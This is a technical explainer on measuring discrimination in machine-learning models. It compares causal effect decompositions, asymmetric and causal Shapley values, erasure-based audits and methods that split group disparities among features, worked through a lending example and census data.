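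Most of the rest probably comes from the meaning of "direct". An effect is direct only relative to a graph, and it includes every path through variables the graph omits. The graph with education and hours omits occupation, marital status and relationship, so any effect of sex on income through those variables counts as direct. The forest had all three as inputs, and the attribution went to them. Similarly, in the lending example, an analyst who left job history out of the graph would report a direct effect of 0.26, while one who included it as a mediator would report 0.02. The marginal value of $A$ in the bank's model would be 0.01 for both.

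The second graph that Berarducci and colleagues tried clearly shows the dependence on such choices. In it, relationship and native country are confounders, and hours and occupation are mediators.

| | Education as confounder; hours as mediator | Relationship and native country as confounders; hours and occupation as mediators |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
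| Spurious effect | positive, size not given | 16.8 points |

Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second graph that there is "no substantial discrimination" and that the disparity is mainly an artefact of the relationship variable. There is good reason to doubt this, because sex should not affect a confounder, and the categories of relationship include "husband" and "wife". If relationship is a mediator instead, much of the 16.8 points is an indirect effect of sex. The researchers themselves treat relationship as a mediator when they analyse race.

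The calculation also runs into the problem of impossible people. For the total effect, the analyst compares the sexes within each combination $z$ of the confounders and averages over the whole population:

$$\text{TE} = \sum_z \bigl[P(y \mid A=1, z) - P(y \mid A=0, z)\bigr]\,P(z).$$

One of the terms requires the income of women who are husbands. The researchers' program adds one imaginary record per income class to every combination, so a combination with no real records gets a 50% chance of a high income. This could substantially bias the estimated effects. It may also explain why the total variation fell from 19 to 17.4 points, since total variation is the gap between men and women, which does not depend on the graph.

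Plečko and Bareinboim chose differently when they studied the pay of government employees in 2018 census data. They put family status and education among the mediators and kept age, race and nationality as confounders. Men earned $14,000 a year more than women on average. The direct effect was $9,980 (± $1,049), the indirect effect was $5,126 (± $778), and the reported spurious effect was −$1,675. If the spurious effect narrows the gap, the three add up to about $13,400, close to the full gap. Here too, the "direct" effect includes anything about a job that the data don't record.

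### Can race or sex be a separate cause?

These calculations depend on the assumption that we can imagine changing a person's race or sex and letting the consequences follow. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have argued that this assumption is mistaken. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) explain their argument clearly in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, though they disagree with it.

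Some critics argue that causal models cannot represent racial discrimination. They start from the common view that someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if race causes worse treatment. In a causal model, race can be a cause only if we can change it by itself and trace the results, a requirement known as modularity. But race is socially constructed. It consists partly of norms about names, neighbourhoods, schooling and work, so changing someone's race also changes what those things mean. If we imagine a Black man named Jamal, with a degree from Howard University, as white and keep his name and degree, an employer would no longer infer the same things from them. Dembroff and colleagues have made a similar argument about sex.

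In the bank example, the objection is that nobody can clearly separate $A$ from $M$. If insecure work is part of what it means to belong to group 0 in that society, then calling 0.02 the direct effect and 0.24 the indirect effect treats part of group membership as a separate variable.

Some defenders of causal models reply by replacing race with something that people can change. Greiner and Rubin proposed using the perception of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The names changed the race employers were likely to infer, not anyone's actual race. Sen and Wasow proposed studying the components of race one at a time, and Weinberger proposed studying signals of race.

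Asking about a change in how the attribute is perceived makes the question more precise, but the result depends on whose perception changes and when. If only the bank perceives an applicant differently, on the day of the application, the job history is already fixed and the effect on the score is 0.02. If employers had perceived the applicant differently for twenty years, the job history might have changed too.

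Mossé and colleagues consider these replies inadequate and offer another. They treat race as a higher-level description of many lower-level features, much as red is a higher-level description of crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, then it pecks at a crimson object because the object is red. An object can't change from red to blue without changing its exact shade, but its redness can still be a cause. In the same way, changing race always means changing some of the features that constitute it. The analyst has to state which features those are, and others can then dispute the choice.

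Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes a premise he thinks both sides share, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. He defines the effect as one on the decision-maker, by comparing that person's responses to two differently racialized people, who may also differ in other ways. For example, one could compare a prosecutor's responses to a Black and a white arrestee from the same poor, largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn, or to a Black arrestee from there and a white one from Manhattan's wealthy Upper East Side. The first comparison holds all else equal, while the second lets neighbourhood vary as it typically does between the races. Leavitt counts the difference in responses as an effect of race in both cases.

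Holding other traits equal can change whether a study finds an effect. Leavitt reanalysed a campaign experiment to see whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. He found no such preference when the candidates' other traits were equal, but he did find one when those traits varied with ethnicity as they do in society.

If the decision-maker is the bank's model, Leavitt's range runs from 0.02 to 0.26. The effect of $A$ is 0.02, the model's reliance on the entry, when all else is equal. It is 0.26, the demographic parity difference, when job histories vary as they do between the groups. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu's objection applies only to the claim that 0.02 is the whole effect of race, and leaves both numbers unchanged. Leavitt's definition concerns the applicants the model encounters, not how they came by their job histories, so it does not determine how much of the 0.24 difference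 comes from group membership and how much from region.

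## Can attributions be rebuilt to count influence through other variables?

In the lending example, the conditional value of $A$ is the average of two steps, one of 0.13 when group membership comes first and a much smaller one when job history is already known. Rozenfeld pointed out that if membership affects job history and not the other way round, only the first step gives $A$ the right credit.

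### Putting causes first

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced, let the analyst decide how much each order counts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(B_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(B_\pi(i))\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is an order of the features, $B_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in it, and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. The result is the ordinary Shapley value when all the weights are equal. Making them unequal keeps three of Shapley's four properties but drops the rule that equally useful features get equal credit. Frye and colleagues think that rule is too strict when one feature determines another, because an analyst may want to give all the credit to the cause.

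They use conditional expectations for $v$. With marginal expectations, the order makes no difference in the lending example. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) notes the same for its own small examples.

With $A$ first, everyone in group 1 gets +0.13 and everyone in group 0 gets −0.13, a difference of 0.26, which is the whole gap. Job history gets the rest, which is +0.08 for members of group 1 with a steady history and −0.32 for those without one. Job history's values average to zero within each group, so it no longer accounts for any of the gap.

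The attribution matches the gap for every model, because the first step always goes from the overall average to the group's own average. It therefore reflects any disparity, but it gives no more information than comparing the two averages. It would still be 0.13 if region of origin accounted for the difference in job histories.

Frye and colleagues applied the method to their neural network for the 1994 census data. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included marital status, education and occupation. Sex, which had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value, now had the largest value. They attribute this to how well sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours.

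Sex accounted for about 3 percentage points of the network's accuracy, measured as the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer. That is a meaningful amount, because the network was right 85 percent of the time and always predicting a low income would be right 76 percent of the time. This scale also makes gaps look small. If the bank's scores match the true repayment rates, its 26-point gap contributes only $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.26^2 = 0.034$, or 3.4 points of accuracy.

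### Putting a permitted variable first

An auditor who accepts that gender may affect admission through the choice of department, as at Berkeley, can reverse the order. Placing department before gender measures what gender adds once the department is known.

Frye and colleagues tried this on two simulated universities. In the fair one, 62 percent of men and 38 percent of women got in, but only because women applied disproportionately to the more competitive department. In the unfair one, the rates were 64 and 36 percent. Referrals also helped applicants there, and two-thirds of men had one, compared with one-third of women, but the data did not include them. For each university, they trained a neural network on gender, department and test score. When department came first in the ordering, the value attributed to gender was close to zero for the fair university and clearly above zero for the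 unfair one, even though the admission gaps were almost the same.

Ordinary conditional values could not have distinguished the two cases, because gender predicts department in both, but marginal values might have. An accurate model of the fair university does not need gender once it has the department and test score, while a model of the unfair one can use gender as a proxy for the missing referrals.

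The abstract calls the method an "unambiguous test" for unfair discrimination, but the result depends on which variables the auditor permits, and the calculation can't show which choice is right. In the lending example, the mean value of $A$ is 0.13 when $A$ comes first and 0.006 when job history comes first. An auditor who considers job history a legitimate criterion will report 0.006, while one who considers it a product of discrimination will report 0.13.

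### Letting only the consequences respond

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr].$$

The *do* means that the analyst imagines setting the features in $S$ to the person's values, rather than learning them. Setting a feature changes its consequences but not its causes.

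For the applicant from group 1 with a steady job history, assume that $A$ affects $M$ and that nothing else links them. Setting $A$ first raises the expected score by 0.13, from 0.51 to 0.64, as in the conditional calculation. Setting $M$ first raises it to 0.71, rather than the 0.716 from the conditional calculation, because giving someone a steady job does not make them more likely to belong to group 1. Setting $A$ afterwards adds 0.01. The causal Shapley value of $A$ is the average of 0.13 and 0.01, which is 0.07.

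Heskes and colleagues then split this value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the expected score when $A$ is set and the missing features stay as they were. The indirect part is the further change when the missing features change in response to $A$. If $A$ comes first, the direct part is 0.01 and the indirect part is 0.12. If $A$ comes second, job history can no longer change, so the direct part is still 0.01 but the indirect part is zero. Averaged over the two orders, the direct part is 0.01 and the indirect part is 0.06.

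The researchers compare the different Shapley values across four causal structures that all produce the same data. Their model ignores the first feature, like the version of the bank's score that ignores $A$, $0.31 + 0.40M$. With the bank's numbers, a member of group 1 gets these values for $A$:

| Link between $A$ and $M$ | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ affects $M$ | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
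| $M$ affects $A$ | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| A common cause affects both | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Each affects the other | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

This score has no term for $A$, so every nonzero entry is an indirect effect. The marginal column is all zeros because the marginal calculation ignores how the missing features depend on the known ones. The conditional column is the same in every row because every row has the same data. The asymmetric value is wrong in the third row, where it attributes to $A$ an association produced by a common cause. Only the causal column is zero exactly when $A$ has no effect on $M$.

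Heskes and colleagues also tested the method on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., where season affects temperature much as group membership may affect job history. They compared a day in October with a day in December, both about 13 °C, for which the model predicted roughly 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. The marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also attributed them partly to season, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December.

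### How much of the indirect effect remains

The causal value of $A$ in the lending example is +0.07 in group 1 and −0.07 in group 0. The difference between the groups is 0.14, but the total effect of group membership is 0.26 under the same assumptions. Half of the indirect effect goes to job history because it comes first in half of the orders.

The share shrinks further as the chain gets longer. If group membership affects schooling, schooling affects job history, and only job history enters the score, membership gets credit only in orders where it comes before both of the others, which is a third of them. A strong effect that passes through many recorded steps can therefore produce a short bar.

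An analyst who wants the total effect can use the causal value function and average over only the orders that put causes first. In the lending example, this gives the full 0.13. Heskes and colleagues think this combination may suit cases with a clear order in time, but they consider the ordinary average over all orders safer when the analyst may have the causal structure wrong.

### The assumed graph

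*shapr* (2025) describes software that computes asymmetric and causal values in R and Python. The user arranges the features into groups, with causes before effects, and for causal values also states whether a common cause links the features within each group. This requires much less information than a complete causal model, but the user can be forced to choose between two wrong answers.

In the earlier case where region of origin accounts for a third of the difference in job histories, the correct causal value of $A$ is 0.05, made up of a direct part of 0.01 and an indirect part of 0.04. If the bank's data contain only $A$ and $M$, the user can either put $A$ before $M$, which gives 0.07, or declare a common cause, which gives 0.01. To get 0.05, the user would need data on region.

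Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions negate the benefits of their method, and advise having an expert check those assumptions. In a fairness audit, the people who choose the causal graph may have a stake in the result. A lender could declare that a common cause explains every correlation with race, and the causal values would then equal the marginal ones.

### Where asymmetric values mislead

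Adding a causal link with zero effect can still change asymmetric Shapley values. Suppose a lender approves members of group 1 only if they have a steady job history and members of group 0 only if they don't, and half of each group has a steady job history. Changing group membership ($A$) while holding job history ($M$) fixed would reverse every decision. For an approved applicant, the ordinary Shapley values of $A$ and $M$ are 0.25 each. If the analyst assumes that $A$ might affect $M$ and puts $A$ first in the ordering, $A$ gets zero and $M$ gets 0.50, although the two features are unrelated in the data.

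Heskes and colleagues use this pattern, known as XOR, as an objection to asymmetric values. Causal values stay at 0.25 each, because a link with no strength does not change what happens when the analyst sets a feature. The example also shows a drawback of making an attribution match the group gap. Both groups have a 50 percent approval rate, so the gap is zero, and for the same reason the asymmetric value also fails to show that the lender uses $A$.

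*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) finds that the problem is more general. It measures how much of the variation in an outcome each feature explains. If the outcome is $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$, with two independent features that follow the same bell curve, the features matter equally, but whichever comes second in the ordering gets three times as much credit. If the outcome is $X_1 X_2$, the second gets all of it. When features work in combination, putting a cause first therefore reduces its credit, although the ordering is meant to increase it.

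They found a real case in data on violent crime in US communities. The share of residents aged 12 to 29 explained 7.58 percent of the variation in crime rates, and the share of men who had never married explained 9.22 percent. Together the two features explained 22.70 percent, more than the sum of 16.80 percent, although their correlation of 0.79 would lead one to expect less than the sum. If age comes first, it gets 7.58 points and marriage gets 15.12. If marriage comes first, it gets 9.22 points and age gets 13.48.

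Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric values with additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature and so cannot contain such combinations. In an additive model, the two features together explained 10.83 percent, and the second got less credit than it would have alone. Restricting the model this way can make predictions worse. For the crime data, the unexplained share of the variation rose only from 38 to 41 percent, but for air pollution in five Chinese cities it rose from 63 to 83 percent. The restriction also doesn't help an auditor who has to explain a model that a lender already uses.

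### Erasing the attribute's traces

Another group of methods needs no causal graph. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) alter the data until the other features no longer reveal the attribute, run the unchanged model on the altered data, and measure how much accuracy it loses.

The auditor alters one feature at a time and as little as possible. For a number such as income, the auditor shifts each group's values towards a common distribution that lies between the groups' own. For a category, the auditor changes just enough entries to make the groups' proportions match. In the lending example, the auditor removes the record of a steady job history from 30 percent of group 1 and adds one for 30 percent of group 0, so that 50 percent of each group has one.

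Suppose the bank approves applicants who score above 0.5, and its scores match the true repayment rates. Its decisions are then right for 70.6 percent of applicants. On the altered data they are right for 58.0 percent, so the indirect influence of $A$ is 12.6 percentage points. Scrambling only the entry for $A$ would not change the accuracy, because no decision depends on that entry.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that processing features one at a time may leave some influence in place. For example, if two yes-or-no features always match in group 1 and always differ in group 0, the two together reveal a person's group perfectly, even though neither does so alone.

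Measuring influence by lost accuracy can also miss influence that doesn't make decisions more accurate. For example, a lender might reject people from certain neighbourhoods, where mostly members of group 0 live, even though the residents repay as often as anyone else. Erasing the link between neighbourhood and group would not make the decisions less accurate, so an auditor would find no influence. The auditor could avoid this by counting how many of the model's decisions change when the link is erased.

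Marx, Phillips and colleagues, in *Disentangling Influence*, apply SHAP to a new representation of each person's record. One neural network compresses the record into a code. A second predicts the sensitive attribute from the code, and the first is trained to make that prediction fail. A third reconstructs the record from the code and the attribute. The researchers then treat the code and the attribute as the model's inputs. Changing the attribute then changes every feature it helps to predict, and SHAP attributes the effect of those changes on the model's output to the attribute.

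If the networks did this perfectly in the lending example, the global score for $A$ would be 0.13, compared with 0.01 in an ordinary marginal audit. Like the conditional value, this score measures association, so it includes any part of the gap that comes from region. It is more reliable as an average than for one person, because the networks can only estimate which members of group 0 would have had a steady job in group 1.

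In a test with a known answer, a model added two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and ignored several columns derived from them, such as $2x$ and $x^2$. SHAP credited only $x$ and $y$. With a perfect hand-built encoding, the new method credited the derived columns equally, as it should. With an encoding the networks had learned, its scores were noisier, and it also credited some columns of pure noise.

On the 1994 census data, Marx and colleagues found substantially more influence for sex than an ordinary SHAP audit did. The true influence of some features could be even larger, because the codes still contained information about rare categories. They also compared their results with the method of Adler and colleagues, which gave low scores to being married and being a husband. They suggest that this method missed the influence of those features because it detects only links between pairs of features.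 The scores from Marx and colleagues do not add up to the prediction, because each attribute needs a separate set of networks and its own version of the data.

### Proposals from 2026

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) addresses collider bias, a problem that arises when features are consequences of the outcome. A high blood glucose reading can come from diabetes or from a recent breakfast. Among patients with the same reading, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, because breakfast explains the reading. Conditional Shapley values therefore make a large breakfast look protective. Causal Shapley values do the same, since the model has learned to correct for breakfast.

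Their solution is to observe the feature of interest but set the others by intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)].$$

Averaging this over the sets $S$ with Shapley's weights gives breakfast a value of zero.

The same bias can hide the effect of a sensitive attribute. In the earlier example with family savings, belonging to group 1 raised the chance of repayment by 8 points, but the gap between groups was only 2 points among people with the same job history. For a member of group 1 with a steady job history, learning $A$ raises the expected repayment rate by 0.4 points after observing job history, but by 4 points after setting it.

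The bank could make this correction only if it had recorded savings, because the method assumes a known graph with no hidden common causes. The values describe the outcome rather than a particular model, and they generally don't add up to the prediction. They also include ordinary association between $A$ and the outcome when no other feature is set, so they don't separate the effect of group membership from that of region.

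*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to the arrows in a causal graph instead of the features. Each feature's credit is the sum of the credit for its outgoing arrows. The paper criticizes causal Shapley values for crediting an intermediate feature with influence it inherited. Asymmetric Shapley values avoid this, but they give a cause no credit for working in combination with its effects.

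For the applicant with a score of 0.72, the method assigns 0.12 to the arrow from $A$ to job history, 0.01 to the arrow from $A$ to the score, and 0.08 to the arrow from job history to the score. $A$ therefore has 0.13 in total, the same as its asymmetric value, but the analyst can also see that 0.01 of it is direct. The method also improves on asymmetric values for the lender that treats the two groups in opposite ways, giving $A$ about 0.17 instead of zero. However, $A$ would get 0.25 if the graph had no arrow from $A$ to job history, even though that link has no strength in this case.

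In a test on census income data, the arrow method had an average error of 0.12, compared with 0.21 for causal values, 0.29 for marginal values and 0.63 for asymmetric values. The researchers built the benchmark by splitting features into a separate copy for each arrow, which is close to the idea behind their own method, so the ranking is weak evidence that the method is better in general. The six features included race but not sex.

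All of these calculations become slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by following the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input, along a path that respects the causal graph. The result splits into direct and indirect parts, and a feature that the model never takes as input can still get credit. On simulated data with a known causal structure, the method was as accurate as causal Shapley values and took minutes instead of hours. The paper's other tests used gene activity data. The method requires a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network, so an auditor could not apply it directly to the boosted trees that developers often use for tables of personal data.

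## Can the disparity itself be divided among the features?

Asymmetric and causal Shapley values change the share of a prediction assigned to the sensitive attribute. An analyst who mainly wants to know where a gap between groups comes from can instead explain the gap directly.

### From predictions to gaps

For each person, the average score and the SHAP values add up to that person's own score:

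$$f(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)] + \sum_i \phi_i(x).$$

Average both sides over group 1, do the same for group 0, and subtract. The average score cancels, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[f \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid A=0] = \sum_i \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[\phi_i \mid A=0]\bigr).$$

Each term on the right is one feature's share of the gap. Lundberg, one of SHAP's two creators, proposed this decomposition in 2020, and the SHAP documentation demonstrates it on a simulated lender.

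In the lending example, $A$ has an attribution of +0.01 for everyone in group 1 and −0.01 for everyone in group 0, so its share is 0.02. Job history has an attribution of +0.20 for people with a steady job history and −0.20 for the rest. Its average attribution is $0.8 \times 0.20 - 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.12$ in group 1 and −0.12 in group 0, so its share is 0.24. The two shares add up to the full gap of 0.26.

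The decomposition uses the same attributions as the SHAP bar chart, but it keeps their signs and compares the groups, whereas the chart drops the signs and averages over everyone. The size of a group therefore doesn't affect the result. The 20-point penalty has a share of 0.20 even when it falls on only 1 percent of the population, the case in which its bar shrank to 0.004. For a linear model, the shares are the terms of the gap identity given earlier, but the decomposition works for any model.

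Ranking the shares can still mislead. At the bank with 50 weak proxies, $A$ again has the largest share, although the other features together account for most of the gap.

The split also depends on the kind of Shapley value. For the lending example, the possibilities include:

| Attribution | Share of $A$ | Share of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Conditional | 0.136 | 0.124 |
| Causal, if $A$ affects $M$ | 0.14 | 0.12 |
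| Asymmetric, with $A$ first | 0.26 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 0.26, so a correct total is not evidence that the split is right. The SHAP documentation uses marginal values, so its shares show which inputs the model turns into a gap, but not why the groups differ on those inputs.

### A simulated lender

Lundberg's simulation has 10,000 applicants, about half of them women. Four hidden qualities, such as income stability and spending restraint, determine who defaults, and none of them is related to sex. The lender sees only job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments, and a boosted-tree model predicts default from these. The gap is the difference between women's and men's average predicted risk, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of default). Lundberg then adds errors to the records:

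| Error in the records | Gap in predicted risk | Features that account for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | None |
| Women's incomes too low | Women look riskier | Reported income |
| Too few late payments for women | Women look safer | Late payments |
| Too few defaults for women | None | None |
| Too few defaults for women; model also uses a purchase score | Women look safer | Purchase score |
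| Too few defaults and understated job histories for women; model also uses the purchase score | None measurable | Purchase score and job history, in opposite directions |

In the second row, the simulation lowers each woman's reported income by a random amount of up to $30,000. The decomposition traces the disparity to reported income, but Lundberg warns that the result would look the same if women really earned less. The lender therefore can't tell from the attributions whether the records contain errors, which it could correct to make the model more accurate and narrow the gap, or whether it has to decide how to treat a real difference in risk.

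The fourth row shows label bias. The records show defaults for 30 percent of women when the true rate is 40 percent, but no gap appears, because none of the four features reveals who is a woman. The lender then adds a score for purchases of "brand X", which correlates with sex but has nothing to do with default. The model uses this score to reproduce the error in the labels, so the disparity is attributed to the score even though it was measured correctly.

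The same thing can happen in the lending example. Suppose people with the same job history repay equally often in both groups, and $A$ has a coefficient of 0.02 only because the bank failed to record some of group 0's repayments. While $A$ is in the model, the label bias appears as $A$'s share. If the bank deletes $A$ and refits the model, job history's share rises from 0.24 to 0.247. The extra 0.007 is label bias, but the decomposition assigns it to job history.

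In the last row, two errors roughly cancel, so a test of demographic parity detects neither, while the decomposition shows both. But the errors don't cancel for every individual. A woman who has never shopped at brand X loses points because her job history is understated, and she gains none to offset the loss.

Lundberg then adds sex to the model's inputs. The purchase score's entire share of the disparity moves to sex, while job history's share stays the same. He concludes that the purchase score's share was due to label bias and job history's to errors in the feature. But sex can get a share without any label bias. A model that knows an applicant's sex can also use it to correct for women's understated job histories, much as a college's model with access to race could correct for weak recommendation letters. If the default labels were accurate, a well-fitted model would predict the same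 average risk for both sexes, so sex would need a share that offset job history's. In real data, sex's share would also include differences from causes the lender never recorded, such as family savings.

### Zero shares and equal treatment

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, object that zero shares are neither necessary nor sufficient for demographic parity. They define parity strictly, requiring the whole distribution of scores, not only the average, to be the same in each group.

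To show that zero shares are not sufficient, they use a model that subtracts one yes-or-no feature from another. The four combinations are equally common, and a person's group depends on whether the two features match:

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Half of each group has each feature, so both shares are zero, and the average score is zero in both groups. But a lender that approves scores above 0.5 would approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

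Features can have nonzero shares even when the two groups' scores are equal. Suppose everyone in group 1 has a steady job and no home, everyone in group 0 has a home and no steady job, and a bank adds 0.40 to an applicant's score for either. All applicants get the same score, yet job history has a share of +0.40 and home ownership a share of −0.40.

Neither case contradicts Lundberg's decomposition, which concerns averages. The analyst can fix the first case by decomposing approvals instead of scores. Each of the two features then contributes 25 percentage points to the 50-point gap in favour of group 0.

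Mougan and colleagues also prove that, for a linear model with independent features, the attribute's own SHAP values are zero exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. This equivalence does not hold when features are correlated. For example, $A$ has zero attribution in the bank's score that ignores it, but the gap is 0.24. *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations* (2020) nevertheless treats the two conditions as equivalent in general.

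Instead of comparing averages, they propose a criterion they call equal treatment, which a model satisfies if its attributions, taken together, are statistically independent of group membership. A score is the sum of its attributions and a constant, so a model that satisfies equal treatment gives the groups the same distribution of scores. The reverse does not hold, since the bank that rewards either a job or a home gives everyone the same score but fails equal treatment.

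To test for it, the analyst splits the records into three parts and trains the model on the first. The analyst uses the second part to train another classifier, the "inspector", to guess each person's group from the SHAP values of the features other than the sensitive attribute. The analyst then tests the inspector on the third part by measuring its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

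Mougan and colleagues ran the test on census survey records from California, with boosted trees as the models and logistic regression as the inspector. For comparison, they trained another inspector on the predictions alone. These are some of the results:

| Prediction | Racial groups compared | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Asian and "other" | 0.794 | 0.709 |
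| Income | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Employment | "Other" and Black | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

The attributions revealed more than the predictions in all 36 comparisons. In the fourth row, the predictions contain almost no information about whether a person is Asian or Black, while the attributions contain a good deal. For randomly assigned groups, the AUC was 0.501. The inspector was also unaffected by proxies that the model did not use. In simulations where one feature correlated with the group but not with the outcome, an inspector trained on the raw features raised a false alarm, while the one trained on attributions did not.

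The AUC does not measure the size of a disparity. In the lending example, an inspector given the attribution of job history has an AUC of 0.80. If the bank cut the coefficient on job history from 0.40 to 0.04, the gap would fall from 0.26 to 0.044, but the AUC would still be 0.80 because the inspector only has to distinguish the two values. This may also be why the choice between marginal and conditional values hardly mattered in their tests with linear models. For income, the AUC changed only in the sixth decimal place.

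The name "equal treatment" is also questionable, because a model can apply one formula to everybody and still fail the test. The score $0.31 + 0.40M$ does so because the groups have different job histories. Yet Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, says that a model which fails the test subjects people to "distinct, biased decision logic". The original paper gives blind review of conference papers as a model of equal treatment, but reviewers who judged only quality would fail the test if average quality differed between countries.

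The test needs each person's group but not the true outcomes, so an analyst can run it on a deployed model before anyone knows who will repay. Mougan Navarro (2025) develops it for this purpose in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*.

### Randomising one input at a time

Another way to find the source of a gap is to scramble an input and see whether the gap shrinks. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define a feature's influence on a group disparity as

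$$\iota(i) = \bigl|\text{gap}\bigr| - \bigl|\text{gap with input } i \text{ randomised}\bigr|.$$

The analyst randomises an input by shuffling its values among people, as in permutation importance, and must be able to run the model on the altered records.

In the lending example, randomising $A$ reduces the gap in scores from 0.26 to 0.24, and randomising job history reduces it to 0.02. Their influences are therefore 0.02 and 0.24, the same as Lundberg's shares. The two methods differ when features offset each other. In the earlier variant where the bank also rewards home ownership, the gap is only 0.02, with shares of +0.24 for job history and −0.24 for home ownership. Randomising job history widens the gap to 0.22, and randomising home ownership widens it to 0.26, so both have a negative influence. These influences correctly show that the gap would not shrink if the model stopped responding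 to either feature, but they no longer add up to the gap.

Datta and colleagues applied the method to the 1994 census records. Sex ranked ninth of 13 features by its influence on individual predictions of income. But randomising it reduced the gap between men and women by 7 percentage points, more than any other feature except marital status, which reduced it by 9. Randomising the relationship feature widened the gap by 9 points. Some of these changes may be artefacts, since randomising one of these features without the others creates contradictory records, such as a husband who has never married.

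In a second experiment, a model predicted arrests from survey data on young Americans. Drug history was correlated with race, so it would usually be suspected of contributing to the disparity. But randomising it widened the racial gap in predictions by 8 points, so the model's use of drug history had been narrowing the gap.

They also trained four types of income model, each with and without gender as an input. Gender's average influence on individual predictions was between 0.012 and 0.044 in the models that had it, and necessarily zero in those that did not. But the correlation between gender and the predictions stayed between 0.213 and 0.220 in all eight models.

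### Joint effects

Some gaps arise from a combination of features. When the bank in the lending example sets its cut-off at 0.71, it approves only members of group 1 with a steady job history, and the gap in approvals is 80 points. Lundberg's method attributes 50 of those points to $A$ and 30 to job history, but a reader can't tell from this split that an applicant needs both to be approved.

Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *How Biased are Your Features?*, give combinations a share of their own. They start from the fact that if a group's approval rate is $p$, the variance of its decisions is $V = p(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by $1-p$ gives back the approval rate, so the gap is

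$$p_1 - p_0 = \frac{V_1}{1-p_1} - \frac{V_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Statisticians have standard methods for splitting a variance into a part for each feature and a part for each combination of features. Ghosh and colleagues split each group's variance this way. They call the difference between a feature's scaled parts in the two groups its "fairness influence function".

They illustrate it with a decision tree that uses fitness and income to decide eligibility for health insurance. The tree accepts 69.5 percent of young applicants and 16.5 percent of elderly ones. Of the 53-point gap, the method assigns 35.5 points to fitness, 9.8 to income and 5.5 to the two in combination. These add up to slightly less than 53 because the parts are estimates. They then lower the income threshold for less fit applicants, which helps the elderly, who tend to have higher incomes. The gap almost disappears, with fitness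 still contributing 32.2 points but income now contributing −38.8.

A serious limitation of the method is that the sensitive attribute cannot get a share by itself, because everyone in a group has the same value and the attribute therefore has no variance within the group. At the cut-off of 0.71, all 80 points go to job history, although the bank rejects every member of group 0 who has the same job history as the people it approves. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the extreme case, in which a classifier accepts everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Every feature's share is then zero, even though the attribute is solely responsible for the gap.

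In their results for the COMPAS data on reoffending, a logistic regression predicted reoffending 17.4 points more often for non-Caucasian defendants than for Caucasian ones. The number of prior offences accounted for 10 points and race for zero. The zero follows from the method and is not evidence that the model did not use race.

Ghosh and colleagues report that their shares add up to the gap more accurately than Lundberg's SHAP-based shares. For logistic regression on the census data, the median error was 0.011 with their method and 2.751 with SHAP. But a gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, and SHAP values add up to whatever output they explain. The most likely reason for the 2.751 error is that the SHAP values explained log-odds while the gap was in approval rates. For decision trees on the same data, SHAP had the smaller error, 0.027 compared with 0.081 for their method.

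### Without access to the model

An outside auditor may have only a university's records of applicants and decisions. The decisions may also depend partly on human judgement, which can't be rerun with altered inputs. *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory* (Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover, 2022) proposes a measure for this situation and compares it with one that requires access to the model.

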